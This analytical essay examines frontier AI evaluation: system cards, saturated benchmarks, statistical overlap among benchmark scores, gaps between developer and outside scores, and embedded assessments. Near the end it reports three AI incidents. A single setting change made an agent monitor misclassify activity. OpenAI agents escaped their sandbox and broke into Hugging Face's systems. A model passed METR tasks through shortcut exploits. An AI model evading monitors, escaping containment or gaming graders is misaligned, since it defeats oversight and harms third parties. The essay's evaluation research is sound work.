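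In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does clearly specified research jobs under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. Agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex, so a task of that length probably needs a good deal of it. OpenAI's definition allows for this, but readers may take "automated" to mean that the system needs little human direction.

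The classifier's success rates leave out sessions whose outcome was unclear. If 40 out of 100 sessions clearly succeeded, 20 clearly failed and 40 were unclear, the published rate would be 40 out of 60, or 67%, while the real rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. If unclear sessions became rarer over the year, the published rate could also change without any change in the agents. OpenAI does not report how many sessions it left out or how often the classifier agrees with a human judge, and it describes its methods as preliminary.

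In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised the work that Claude led. Anthropic noted that it used its own models to make the ratings behind this figure. If those models overrate the contributions of similar models, the share would be inflated, and outsiders have no sample of the work to check. Human judges could rate some of the same projects without seeing the models' ratings, which would at least show how much the two sets of ratings differ.

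Even perfect records of this kind would cover only what researchers use a model for, so they would miss any ability that nobody at the company has thought to try. Staff also give agents harder work once they trust them with easier work, which can hold down the success rate even as the models improve. Fixed tests avoid this second problem, as long as they have not become too easy for the models.

### When the tests run out

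Many of OpenAI's internal tests have become too easy for its models. OpenAI retired its internal set of hacking exercises and CVE-Bench, which it had used to judge High ability in cybersecurity, because models had saturated them. Monorepo-Bench, an older test of self-improvement, was nearly saturated, and OpenAI dropped another after finding that it contained problems no model could solve under the test conditions. In biology, OpenAI is considering retiring two of the four tests it uses for the High level. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the same pattern across the field, with models taking only months to saturate evaluations meant to last for years.

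A new public benchmark did not solve the problem. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspects that memorization inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI then built an internal version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra also far outperformed its predecessor on that version, so memorization probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

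OpenAI also had its security experts supervise Astra while it attacked real software. The experts supplied a goal, source code and standard tools, but no ideas. Astra had a working attack on a browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the browser build it had attacked lacked some of the public release's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the public release in another 12 hours. It also broke the protections of an operating system within 12 hours.

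This was much closer to OpenAI's definition of Critical ability than any fixed set of exercises. A model can meet that definition by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. With only two targets, OpenAI still had to use judgement when it declared that Astra had reached the level. But the company could get past the saturated benchmarks without an outside one because it had skilled staff, time and software to attack.

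Anthropic had more trouble finding a replacement when it assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. Most of its tests of autonomous work were saturated, so it relied mainly on the staff survey that METR judged to be weak evidence. Only 16 people responded. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the questions. The most important was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%.

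That answer covers too wide a range of probabilities. The survey would have shown the same unanimous result whether all 16 respondents put the chance at 1% or at 40%. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting respondents write in any percentage.

Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and wrote in the system card that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then claimed in its risk report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But Anthropic privately told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It still objected to contacting only the people whose answers implied higher risk, because this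 could correct only errors that overstated the risk.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based this view largely on evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including its own evaluations and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of science. With only the report's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. Outside testing therefore filled a gap in the published argument. Whether it also filled a gap in Anthropic's knowledge is less clear, because Anthropic had reached the same conclusion without it.

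Anthropic also tracks its models with a version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview in April and revised it the next day to distinguish its "internal fork" of the index from Epoch AI's public version. It had also shared results from the index with METR during the review of Opus 4.6. OpenAI used Epoch AI's classification of the work involved in AI research to sort what its agents were doing. By that count, high-level planning made up a tiny part of the agents' output, although an important decision can take very few words.

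A company that borrows a method in this way may learn nothing from the outside group's own results, since it can run the method privately on better data. But it gains a way to interpret numbers it already had. The bottleneck claim tends to leave out this contribution because it is about whether developers have enough tests.

### Critics of the cards

Most outside criticism of system cards concerns the reasoning between a test result and a conclusion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic was right to release that model under its existing safeguards, but that its process "is breaking down" and could not be trusted to give the right answer for Opus 5. METR similarly accepted the conclusion but rejected the argument for it. A company can reason poorly and still reach the right conclusion while its models are well short of the danger level, because almost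 any method would.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, begins its risk assessment by comparing the model with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had already judged the alignment risk from Fable 5 to be very low, and Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying tendencies. This reasoning is sensible if the earlier judgement was sound, but a mistake about Fable 5 could carry over into the assessment of Opus 5, however carefully Anthropic compared the two.

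Mowshowitz made a different complaint in *Claude Opus 4.8*. Anthropic had changed its threshold for the most serious biological risk. Previously, a model had to be able to give significant help to people making new weapons. Now it has to be able to substitute for scarce, world-leading human experts, which is harder. Anthropic called this a revision in its safety policy but a clarification in the system card. Mowshowitz had the stronger argument, because making a threshold harder to reach can reverse a decision even if every score stays the same. He could spot the change by comparing the two documents, without access to the model.

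Critics can find more faults when a company publishes more. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 "stingy" after reading Anthropic's much longer ones. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a forum post on the Opus 4.6 card, describes gaps between Anthropic's account and its evidence, but also calls the company more open than any other frontier developer and says this openness made the criticism possible. So a long list of published faults may mean that a company is open rather than bad.

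Anthropic responded to METR's criticism. METR expected Anthropic to correct the claim about the survey, so it dropped two objections from the updated version of its review. The corrections were to Anthropic's description of the evidence, and METR did not report that Anthropic had run any new test of Opus 4.6.

Anthropic had more evidence than its report contained. During the review, it gave METR an analysis of how staff used the model, examples of the model's mistakes and some results from its monitoring for signs of faster research. METR found that some of this material pointed towards lower risk. OpenAI also has internal tests that it does not name or describe. It recommends one version of HealthBench over another because improvements on that version better predict improvements on these tests.

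Readers therefore cannot tell from the cards how large a developer's test suite is. A test missing from a card may not exist, or the company may have kept it private for security or commercial reasons. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that public evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary" releases by companies. Outside reviews have a similar limit. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review. It did not use that right or remove any text, but METR wants future agreements to let developers remove only sensitive passages, without a veto over publication.

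## Statistical overlap between benchmarks

System cards don't describe all of a developer's private tests, so outsiders often cannot check directly whether a new benchmark repeats something the developer already measures. They can check how much it overlaps with other public benchmarks by using a model's scores on those to predict its score on the new one. If the prediction is accurate to within a point or two, running the new benchmark adds very little. If it is far off, the size of the error roughly measures how much new information the benchmark provides.

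### One score behind many tests

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even in unrelated subjects. Researchers measure this with principal component analysis. They start with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and look for the weighted sum of the columns that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. This sum is the first component. The second accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. If the benchmarks were unrelated, each component would account for only a small share of the variation.

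*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied this to 77 publicly available models and tests of general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, programming and other skills. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three for about 97%. An earlier analysis, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), found that a single general factor accounted for 66%, compared with 40–50% in human intelligence tests. According to the paper, similarities between its tests may have inflated the figure.

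The first component captures a smaller share of the variation on newer and more varied tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used only benchmarks created since 2023, and the share was about half. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares benchmarks in pairs, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when two tests rank models in the same order. The median correlation was 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different categories. So a mathematics test typically predicts the order of models on a coding test almost as well as another coding test would.

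Correlations between benchmarks depend heavily on which models are included. Some benchmarks cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, and almost any test would rank those two the same way. A frontier developer usually needs to compare models that are closer in ability, such as its new model and the previous one. Suppose each score is the sum of a model's general ability and an independent, test-specific term with a variance of 1. Among models whose ability has a variance of 9, two such tests correlate at 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. Among models whose ability has a variance of 1, the same tests correlate at only 0.5.

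*BenchScope* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.97 between BBH and MMLU-Pro, two collections of difficult questions, among Alibaba's Qwen models. Among models with at least 30 billion parameters, the correlation was lower but still high, at 0.88.

### Predicting missing scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, tested how well published scores predict each other. They collected 2,604 scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest. Their method combines the average level of each model and each benchmark with a correction based on two further numbers for each. Half of the predictions were within 4.6 percentage points of the real score. In a similar test, using more than two of these further numbers made predictions worse.

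The median error of 4.6 points is not much larger than the noise in the scores. Running the same test twice can change a score by 1 to 3 points, and using a different harness can change it by more than 5. A prediction made without running the test may therefore come about as close to the original score as a second laboratory's measurement. But half of the errors were larger than the median, and even a small error matters near the top of the scale, where a rise from 90% to 95% halves a model's failures.

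Predictions are also least reliable for models with similar scores. They ranked pairs of models correctly 92.1% of the time when the actual scores differed by at least five points, but only 83.8% of the time when closer pairs were included. Zeng and Papailiopoulos caution that a predictable benchmark can still be worth running, because it may show where a model fails or whether its training data included the test data.

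Some benchmarks add much more new information to a suite than others. In *BenchScope*, six benchmarks run on 4,576 models carried the equivalent of 1.66 independent signals. Removing MMLU-Pro lowered this by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, changed it by 0.30. However, *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) points out that a benchmark which others predict poorly may be unlike any other test, and so predict none of them. Such a benchmark gives a developer new information only about what it tests, so it is useful only if that ability matters.

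### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the single-factor finding to predict individual scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper that Google DeepMind funded, set out the model behind its Capabilities Index:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The formula gives an S-shaped curve. Expected scores stay near zero while a model is far too weak for the test, rise steeply once its capability is close to the test's difficulty, and level off near 100%. The researchers estimated all three quantities from 1,324 scores, without using release dates or computing power. They could place every benchmark on the same scale because some models had taken both easy and hard tests. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5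 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%, because the exponent is then zero. The slope determines how quickly the expected score changes from there. In Epoch AI's example, the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI and the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A model with a capability of 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI but only 59% on WeirdML.

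Suppose a model at 145.4 scores 20% on ARC-AGI instead of the expected 50%. The curve predicts 20% for a model 6.6 points less capable, since ln(0.2/0.8)/0.21 is −6.6. The same score on WeirdML would put the model 17.3 points below its usual level. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models improve by 0.55 units a year on their original scale, or roughly 13 to 16 points on the current one. The shortfall on ARC-AGI therefore equals about half a year of progress, and the one on WeirdML more than a year.

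The significance of a gap between a model's expected and actual scores depends on how much scores usually vary around the curve, which Epoch AI estimates for each benchmark. If the standard deviation is 10 points at the middle of the curve, where the expected score is 50%, a score of 20% is three standard deviations too low, while a score of 45% is unremarkable. Scores vary less towards the ends of the curve. Where the expected score is 95%, the same benchmark has a standard deviation of 4.4 points, so a small gap there can be as informative as a much larger one in the middle.

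### A familiar ranking at a new level

If a model scores 20% on a benchmark, it may be weak at that kind of task, or the benchmark may be harder than anyone thought. Other models' scores help to distinguish these explanations. The table shows the scores the formula predicts for three models on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, first at the assumed difficulty and then at a higher one.

| Capability of the model | Expected score if difficulty is 145.4 | Expected score if difficulty is 152 |
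|---|---|---|
| 140 | 25% | 7% |
| 145 | 48% | 19% |
| 150 | 72% | 40% |

If the three models score 7%, 19% and 40%, they rank in the expected order, so a rank correlation would show complete overlap with older tests. A component analysis also misses the difference in average score between benchmarks, because researchers normally subtract each benchmark's average before they begin. The 80% that Ruan and colleagues reported is therefore a share of the differences between models, and does not measure how hard a test is. A benchmark can be redundant by this measure and still show that the best model fails most of the tasks, which a customer or a government may want to know.

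Scores from a few models are enough to estimate a benchmark's difficulty and predict the other scores. A developer that runs a public benchmark on one or two of its own models therefore learns most of what there is to know about the benchmark's difficulty, and doesn't need the rest of the leaderboard.

The difficulty estimate is poor when every model fails, though. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, a score of 2% implies a difficulty 18.5 points above the model's capability, and a score of 1% implies 21.9. If the slope were 0.08, the 2% score would imply a gap of almost 49 points. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had scored well on them yet.

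Benchmark designers also tend to look for tasks that current models fail. Epoch AI suspects that tests on which the top models do badly attract the most attention. Suppose a designer tries many kinds of task on which the index predicts 50%, and the real scores vary around that with a standard deviation of 10 points. A random sample of these tasks would average 50%, but the model's worst tenth would average about 32%. A benchmark built from that tenth would fall about 18 points below the prediction because of how the designer selected the tasks.

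Such a benchmark can still be valuable if the low scores come from real gaps in the model's ability, because a developer can work on them. Scores that are low by chance will drift back towards 50% when someone repeats the test. But even if a score of 32% reflects real gaps, readers who take it as a measure of the model's ability across the whole range of tasks will underestimate the model.

### Models that depart from the trend

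In the work by Ho and colleagues, the index explained on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. Some of the remaining variation follows a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

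Epoch AI's component analysis found the same pattern. Its second component gave positive weight to tasks in which a model operates a computer or works through many steps, and negative weight to video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness" because Claude models were at one end and GPT-5 was at the other. The component was only borderline distinguishable from what random data would produce. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's second factor also has several Claude models at one end and competition mathematics towards the other, but it groups web-search agents with mathematics. The two analyses therefore agree more about where Claude and mathematics fall than about what the second factor measures.

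Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one factor dominates. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance on every task. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of these abilities and developers work on each one. The two worlds produce nearly identical tables of scores, but in a contingent world, models could score far below the trend on a test of something no developer has worked on.

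Epoch AI sees the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world. A better check would be to test an unusual ability and see whether it follows the general trend, but outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model without knowing what it saw in training. A developer knows this about its own models, so it can guess better than outsiders which external tests will give surprising results.

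A general capability index can leave out a whole field, such as cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate scores for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall is stronger in mathematics than in other fields. For the cybersecurity score, Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks because its main collection contained almost none in that field. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that Claude Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits. An advance confined to cybersecurity could hardly have shown up in the general index.

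*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) rates each model separately on abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. These four ratings predicted withheld scores better than a single index did. Part of this gain may come from the human test-takers in the data, who find the puzzles easy and the science hard, while many models show the reverse. Public data are too sparse to establish how many separate abilities there are. In this study, only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs settled on the same four axes only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that newer models in a family usually improve on older ones.

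### What public scores reveal about private suites

Nearly all of this evidence comes from public scores, so it measures how far new public tests overlap with old ones. Developers can read these scores too, so a result that anyone could predict from older public scores should not surprise them. But when a result surprises the public, a developer may already have predicted it from private tests. Public scores can therefore support the bottleneck claim for a redundant benchmark, but they cannot refute it for a benchmark with surprising results.

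In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave some details of a private benchmark suite, which developers rarely do. Its version of the index draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for the new model, which made its capability score very uncertain. Anthropic wrote that the "supply of benchmarks at the frontier is still a bottleneck".

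Under Epoch AI's formulas, hundreds of tests may not be enough, because a score near 100% barely changes when capability does. Such a score has less scatter but still provides little information about how capable the model is. If the tests have equal slopes and independent errors, a hundred scores of 98% are about as informative as eight scores of 50%. Anthropic used its index to estimate how much its models' improvement had sped up. The estimates ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on the date at which it split the trend. Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest source of uncertainty.

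This shortage suggests that a frontier developer does not already have all the measurements it could use, though it need not slow progress, since a company can build a much better model without knowing precisely how much better it is. Anthropic did not report how well its internal tests predict results on new external ones. A developer could find out by recording its predicted score on a new outside benchmark before running it. If it published both scores, outsiders could judge how accurate the prediction was.

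## The same model tested by its developer and by outsiders

Developers rarely publish predictions of this kind, but sometimes a developer and an outside group both publish a score for the same model on the same benchmark. When the scores differ, one side may know something about the model that the other has missed. They may also have tested different versions of the model or given it different tools.

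### Two scores for o3

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI built with professional mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model can run Python code while it works and submits a short program that returns its answer. In December 2024, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said on a livestream that no model on the market had reached 2%, but that OpenAI's new reasoning model, o3, had scored over 25%. Epoch AI published its own result for o3, about 10%, on 18 April 2025, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

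OpenAI released a different version of o3 from the one Chen had described. Candid.Technology quoted Wenda Zhou, of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying that the company had since optimised o3 for speed, cost and everyday use. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, also found that the released o3 performed well below the December preview. Chen's figure also came from "aggressive" settings, in which the model uses much more computing power on each answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* also cites a change from a set of 180 problems to a set of 290.

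If the larger set includes all 180 earlier problems, this change can explain only part of the gap. The December model solved at least 45 of the 180, so it would have scored at least 15.5% on the larger set even if it had failed every added problem. The rest of the gap must come from the model, its computing budget, the harness or chance. Only OpenAI could separate these causes, because no one else had the December version.

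OpenAI probably learned nothing from Epoch AI's figure, because it knew which version it had released. According to a TechCrunch report reposted by BusinessGhana, the results OpenAI published in December also included a lower score that matched the one Epoch AI later found. But people who had heard only the livestream figure learned that it did not describe the model they could use.

### Who has the answers

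OpenAI had also paid for the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI also has the solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising at publication. The contract barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI without permission, which OpenAI gave only ahead of the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about the arrangement. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". According to The Decoder, OpenAI had only verbally agreed not to train on the material.

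A company that keeps such a promise could still gain an advantage, for example by using the problems to choose between versions of a model. The held-out problems allow a rough check for this. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives separate results for GPT-5.4 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model that Epoch AI tested before its release. Tier 4 of FrontierMath contains the hardest problems.

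| Problems | OpenAI has the solutions | Only Epoch AI has the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Epoch AI found that neither difference was statistically significant, and the two differences point in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* had reported a similar result for GPT-5 Pro. Of the eight Tier 4 problems that model solved at least once, five were in the held-out group, although that group contained only 20 of the 48 problems. These results are good evidence against a large unfair advantage. A small one would be hard to detect, because the ten-point difference in Tiers 1–3 has a margin of error of about 15 points.

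Epoch AI also examined how GPT-5.4 Pro had solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved. The model appeared to have found a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. A developer that saw only the correct answer would have credited the model with more original mathematics than it had done, so in this case the outside evaluator could offer OpenAI more than a score.

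### A corrected test and a near-perfect score

In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath to address errors in 42% of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43. OpenAI had the solutions to more than half of the old Tier 4 problems, and any internal score it calculated from them would have been affected by the same errors.

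OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4. Epoch AI has made two of the 43 problems public, and solving 40 of the remaining 41 would give that score. When Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4, OpenAI did not have all of the Tier 4 problems. Unless that has changed, OpenAI needed Epoch AI's help to produce the Astra score, so it is not an internal result that an outside test could confirm or contradict.

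Tier 4 has 41 problems, so each is worth 2.4 points. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post. She found that the Tier 4 score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had dropped from 87.8% (36 problems) to 78% (32) and then risen to 83% (34). A later copy of the table gives 87.8% again. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, but a change of almost ten points is larger than that. Anyone comparing the two companies' models needed a source other than OpenAI to know which figure to believe.

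Astra already solves almost all of Tier 4, so OpenAI would learn very little from running it again. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* uses 68 problems that were still unsolved in August 2026. The model has to write a proof that a computer program can check, on a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two of the problems (3%). Nobody had the solutions when the test began, so it did not matter who owned the answer key.

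### ARC-AGI-3 and the missing memory

A difference in harness caused a much larger gap on ARC-AGI-3. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes abstract turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. Scores depend on how many actions a player needs compared with human testers. Humans can solve every game, but The Decoder reported that every frontier model scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026.

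By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. Two OpenAI staff members write in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that they were "puzzled" by such a low score from a model that had solved an open problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. They examined some of Sol's attempts and found that the harness discarded its private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves.

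OpenAI switched on two settings, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises a long record instead of cutting it. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

The outside score prompted OpenAI to investigate, and the company credited ARC Prize's analysis of an earlier model with inspiring the investigation. But OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, and had trained its models to work with them. It learned more about how ARC Prize was testing Sol than about what Sol could do. It also saw how much performance its customers could lose through poor settings, and advised them to switch. This was not entirely new to OpenAI, which mentions an earlier low score on a public benchmark with the same cause.

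ARC Prize had kept its harness simple so that scores would measure the model and not the work of people who wrote software around it. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This is a good reason to exclude software tailored to particular games, but it does not justify excluding a general memory feature. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet seems to agree, since he accepts general-purpose settings available to every customer, according to the technology blog Noqta.

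ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores on non-public games at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
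|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With OpenAI's memory features and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than its best result on the standard harness. The 62.7% is fairer for comparing companies because every model gets the same interface, but the 99.9% is better evidence of what Astra can do, since the tools it used were general-purpose.

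OpenAI and ARC Prize agree on Astra's 99.9%, but OpenAI's launch table misleads by putting it in the same row as Sol's 7.8%. A footnote explains that Astra ran with the memory settings and Sol with the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the like-for-like comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%, a gain of 55 points instead of 92. OpenAI could have given readers of the table its own evidence that the standard harness held Sol back, which it had published five weeks earlier.

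OpenAI may still have learned from the September results that Astra's skill carried over to the private games, which it should never have seen. OpenAI can run ARC Prize's open-source harness on the public games whenever it likes, but ARC Prize requires developers not to retain any data from the private ones. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, which surprised ARC Prize because it had expected humans to keep their advantage in efficiency for longer. OpenAI may not have been surprised, since it could watch Astra play the public games before launch.

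### Near agreement on Terminal-Bench

The scores for Astra are close on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. OpenAI reports 57.9%, while the Japanese outlet ASCII.jp reported in September 2026 that Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, had measured 60%. Anthropic also gave 57.9% in a comparison of models, but it probably didn't run the test itself. According to Forlini, the scores OpenAI publishes for other companies' models usually come from leaderboards, and Anthropic may well have copied OpenAI's figure in the same way.

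The 2.1-point gap is within the noise that OpenAI described to Forlini, so OpenAI probably learned nothing from the 60% result. Customers, however, gained independent confirmation.

Other results from Artificial Analysis may have been more informative. According to The Next Web, Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's overall index, the same as Sol and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI included this index in its launch table. But Artificial Analysis found that Astra had become worse at several things, including reasoning over long texts. On OpenAI's test of finding items in very long texts, the score had risen from 73.8% to 96.3%. If OpenAI relied on that test alone, it could have missed the weakness that Artificial Analysis found, but its unpublished tests may have shown the same decline.

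### Why outsiders often score lower

Outsiders sometimes elicit better performance from a model than its developer did, but they have several disadvantages. One is that developers can choose which result to publish. OpenAI's launch table gives each model's highest score across all effort levels. Suppose a model performs equally well at six levels, and each run has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the six runs will on average be 2.5 points too high. An outsider who tests one level once will tend to get a lower score, even with an identical set-up.

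External evaluators also often have little time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that they had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In a week, a team can run its existing tests but usually cannot build a harness suited to the new model or repeat failed runs.

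Outside testers' access to a model can be slow. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in summer 2026 that some testers were getting days instead of the weeks they once had. Several groups often had to share one rate-limited connection to the model. Suppose a test has 200 tasks, with five attempts at each and 2 million tokens per attempt, or 2 billion tokens in all. If the connection handles a million tokens a minute and four groups share it equally, the test takes five and a half days. A group with a week would not have time to run it again with a better harness.

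Thorough testing is also expensive. The 12 Astra runs in ARC Prize's table would cost about $359,000 at retail prices, and every run exceeded the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. An outsider who keeps to such a limit may stop before the model reaches its best performance. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget.

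Most outside evaluators can only send the model prompts and read what it produces, so they may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. Charnock and colleagues describe access that would help, such as being able to turn off safety filters or train the model further. If evaluators could also see the probability the model gives to each possible next word, they could estimate how often it behaves a certain way without having to sample hundreds of answers. But developers decide how much access to give, and Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators "have to stay on their good side".

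A lower outside score can also be more accurate than the developer's own if the developer trusts automated grading. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the automated grading implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting shortcuts, and the estimate fell to about six hours when those passes were not counted.

Evaluators rarely learn whether their results were new to the developer. In one case, OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This suggests that METR found nothing startling, but it does not show that OpenAI already knew everything METR reported, because a finding about an ability OpenAI had never tested would not contradict its results.

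OpenAI has started to help outsiders elicit its models' abilities. It gives evaluators specific guidance and asks those who test capabilities to include at least one run in Codex. Since GPT-5, it has also let METR and Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, see records of its models' reasoning. This help should make outside scores more accurate, but could also make them less informative to OpenAI unless outsiders also test the model with their own set-up.

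### Evaluators inside the companies

A more ambitious answer to limited access is to let evaluators work inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines an embedded assessment as one that gives independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, and describes two that took place in 2026.

In March, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. In one case, changing a single setting in the agents' software environment made the monitoring system misclassify their activity, so anyone was much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

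Here an outsider clearly told Anthropic something new about a safeguard. But the finding gave the company no reason to think its models were more capable than it had believed, and it would be little help in building a stronger one.

The other assessment was an investigation of an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped their restricted environment during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They could ask staff how OpenAI had put together the data, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts when they found the first too limited. But they could not question the model involved or look directly at data from OpenAI's infrastructure. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were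 often unreliable.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on a continuing basis. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators access like that of employees. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but made no commitment. In November, OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations access that, on paper, goes well beyond what METR and Redwood Research had during their six days.

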